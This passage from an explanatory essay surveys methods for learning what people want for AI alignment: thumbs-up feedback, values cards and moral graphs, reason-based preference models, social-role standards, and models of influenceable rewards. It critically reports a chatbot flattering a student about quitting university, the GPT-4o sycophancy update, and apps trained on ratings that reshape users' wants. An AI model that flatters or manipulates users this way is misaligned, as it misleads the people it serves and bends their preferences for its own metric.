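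A thumbs-up is deliberate, so this failure differs from a feed's mistake of treating a habit as a wish. Suppose the student tells the chatbot at midnight that she is about to email her university and quit. It calls her brave, and she gives it a thumbs-up. She may sincerely have liked the answer, but OpenAI wanted to know whether it had helped her, and she might not know that until the next morning.

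The best defense of OpenAI's decision to overrule what its users said they liked is that praise usually pleases people because they think they have earned it. If the student learned that the chatbot would have called her brave whatever she had decided, she would probably take back her thumbs-up. If so, her approval depended on a false belief, and one can correct that belief without deciding whether she should stay at university.

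### Asking people for their values

Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they care about when they make a choice, instead of asking which answer they like. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. If the student is picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she needs one that is open and would like one quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she values, which is closeness with her friend.

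A chatbot interviews each person about how a language model should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice about disobedient children. If a person replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about an important choice she has made and what she paid attention to while making it. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what she paid attention to.

Klingefjord's talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* uses honesty to explain why the list matters. One person who wants to be honest notices how a statement feels in his body as he says it. Another checks whether people could read more into her words than she intended. A third backs up his claims with rigorous methods. All three would say they value honesty, but each would want a chatbot to behave differently, so they get different cards.

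People then compare cards written by others and say whether one value is wiser than another in a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against something else. These judgments form a "moral graph", a network whose links lead from less wise values to wiser ones. A ranking algorithm can then find the values that rank highest in each situation.

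They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. One came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants wanted the model to encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Others wanted it to help her find people in her life with more experience. A model could do both, so these values are easier to combine than the two political sides' slogans.

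About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from women who had looked for advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled them experts.

These figures show that people liked the process, which matters if a company wants the public to accept its decisions. They are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. The chatbot writes the card and the person approves it, and people in the choice blindness experiments readily approved false records of their own opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues could test for this by altering some cards and seeing whether people object. The researchers also left training a model on the graph to later work, so the trial doesn't show how such a model would behave.

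The method has some support from the research on choosing homes, in which people reported fairly accurately which features had mattered to them. But in that research the experimenter had selected the choices and could check them. In these interviews people describe choices they consider meaningful, and they may well pick ones they are proud of. The student would probably talk about an afternoon when she studied for love of the subject, not about her evenings with her phone. Her card would then describe her as she sees herself at her best. When other people judge which values are wiser, they are judging what is worth wanting, which may differ from what she wants.

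*AI and My Values* (2026) examines what happens when a machine's picture of a person differs from her own. Participants chatted with a bot called Day, and an AI system drew a graph of their values from the conversations. In 90-minute interviews, the researchers showed them the graph and other summaries for the first time. When the system's assessment differed from what a participant had said about herself, the researchers asked her whether she had a blind spot or the system had made a mistake. Showing people such disagreements is better than silently settling them in favour of one side, but a participant who has a blind spot may confidently blame the machine.

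### Reasons behind a preference

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, however well the systems learn them. A preference doesn't include the reasons behind it, and without those reasons a machine can't tell what the person would want in a new situation.

Suppose the student says she would rather work in the library than at home. She may like the quiet or the lack of phone signal. If the library closes, her ranking alone doesn't show whether a helper should offer her earplugs or a box that locks her phone.

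Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines model people's choices in three stages. For example, a student deciding how to spend her evening first judges each option by several standards, such as loyalty to her friends and progress in her subject. She then tries to weigh these judgements against each other. If they have no common scale, she may fail, leaving a gap in her ranking of the options. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has reached. In this model, she constructs her preferences from her values as she needs them.

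Their example of such a gap is someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and emigrating to a rich country without political freedom. Experiments suggest that gaps or doubts of some kind are common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

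Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a way to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't separate a person's wants from her errors. They suggest that machines assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, the student reaches for her phone out of habit because planning every evening from scratch would take too much effort, and a machine should trust her choices more when she has thought about them for longer. This would exclude the anti-rational account, on which she reliably picks what she hates. But people's behaviour can't establish that they are roughly rational, and the assumption gives the reflective self more weight from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the assumption attractive because it interprets people charitably.

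"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people affected, rather than preferences. A good tutor, for example, doesn't praise a weak essay just because praise makes the student happy. By that standard, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was a failure however many of them gave it a thumbs-up, and seeing this doesn't require a theory of what those users really wanted.

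This is a strong point for narrow roles. A general assistant has a harder job, because doing it well includes finding out what the user wants. Whether it should help the student catch up on her reading or leave university depends on her, so giving the assistant a role doesn't settle how it should learn her preferences. Someone also has to organise the negotiation, and Li warns that groups without the means to take part could end up with systems that serve them worse.

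### Systems that change what they measure

All of these methods measure what a person wants, but the systems that use them can also change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this change mathematically. In standard models of a machine's decisions, the person's reward function is fixed and the machine's actions change only the state of the world, s. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's current wants. A rule of the form T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) then gives the probability that the machine's action, a, will lead to a new state of the world, s′, and new wants, θ′. The same event can therefore be good according to the person's old wants and bad according to the new ones.

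Suppose a video app can leave the student's tastes alone or gradually turn her into a devoted fan of a celebrity she has barely heard of. The table gives invented scores for a typical week in each case.

| Scored by | A week if the app leaves her tastes alone | A week as a fan |
|---|---|---|
| The wants she has now | 6 | 2 |
| The wants she would have as a fan | 1 | 9 |

If the designers train the app to maximize the ratings she gives at the time, it will make her a fan, because she will then rate her weeks at 9 instead of 6. Nobody has to intend this. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training techniques can systematically reward questionable influence when a person's wants can change. If the designers instead told the app to go by the wants she has now, it would leave her alone, but it would also avoid changes she might be very glad of later, such as coming to love biology. Wei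 Dai's imaginary agent posed the same choice between two scores, with the unconscious mind in place of the app.

This influence can also affect records of people's deliberate choices. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people follow as a sign of what they had chosen for themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people are more likely to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the feed that the study compared it with.

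Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference when asked for it. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was weak to begin with. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left their interviews with a better idea of what was important to them. The participants may have discovered this or worked it out for the first time while talking to the chatbot, and they would be equally satisfied either way.

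Kanwal and Tran conclude that because AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, designers should aim to govern how they do so over time. They want changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation. But a person's endorsement can depend on whether she is asked before or after the change. The student might refuse to become a fan if asked now, but be delighted after becoming one, like the woman who had learned not to want to read. A test for manipulation has to look at how the app changed her, because the app may also have changed what she approves of.

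### Values that nobody defines

Researchers often leave these assumptions unstated. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024, and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. Just over half treated values as unchanging. *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a review of 172 papers, also criticizes researchers for using the term "value alignment" imprecisely.

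The exact percentages deserve some caution. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on learning from human feedback or training assistants and looked at papers that cited them, so they were bound to find a lot of work on preferences. Two of the reviewers read each paper and agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated them as unchanging. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on both questions was low. The finding that preferences usually stand in for values is more reliable, since they agreed on that question about 86% of the time.

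A researcher who doesn't define values still has to choose what to measure, and that choice brings in an assumption about the person.

| Method | Evidence used | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement | Replies, shares, viewing time | What holds her attention is what she wants |
| Ranking with a model of two selves | Her visits, with some knowledge of how tempting the posts are | Her reflective self has her actual preferences and decides whether she opens the app |
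| Ranking by stated preference | Her answers about individual posts | She can tell what she wants to see, and her answers count for more than her clicks |
| Reward model from comparisons | Paid raters' choices between two answers | The raters speak for her, and their mistakes are random |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Her verdict just after reading an answer | An answer that she likes is one that helps her |
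| Values cards and a moral graph | Her account of an important choice, and others' views on which values are wiser | She can recognise a true description of her values, and they can improve |
| Modelling reasons and values | Her choices, with the standards by which she judged the options | She constructs her preferences from values that may have no common scale |
| Standards for a social role | Agreement among the people affected | What she wants matters within limits that others help to set |
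| Models of changing wants | Her wants before and after the system acts | The system can change what she wants, so someone must decide which of her wants count |
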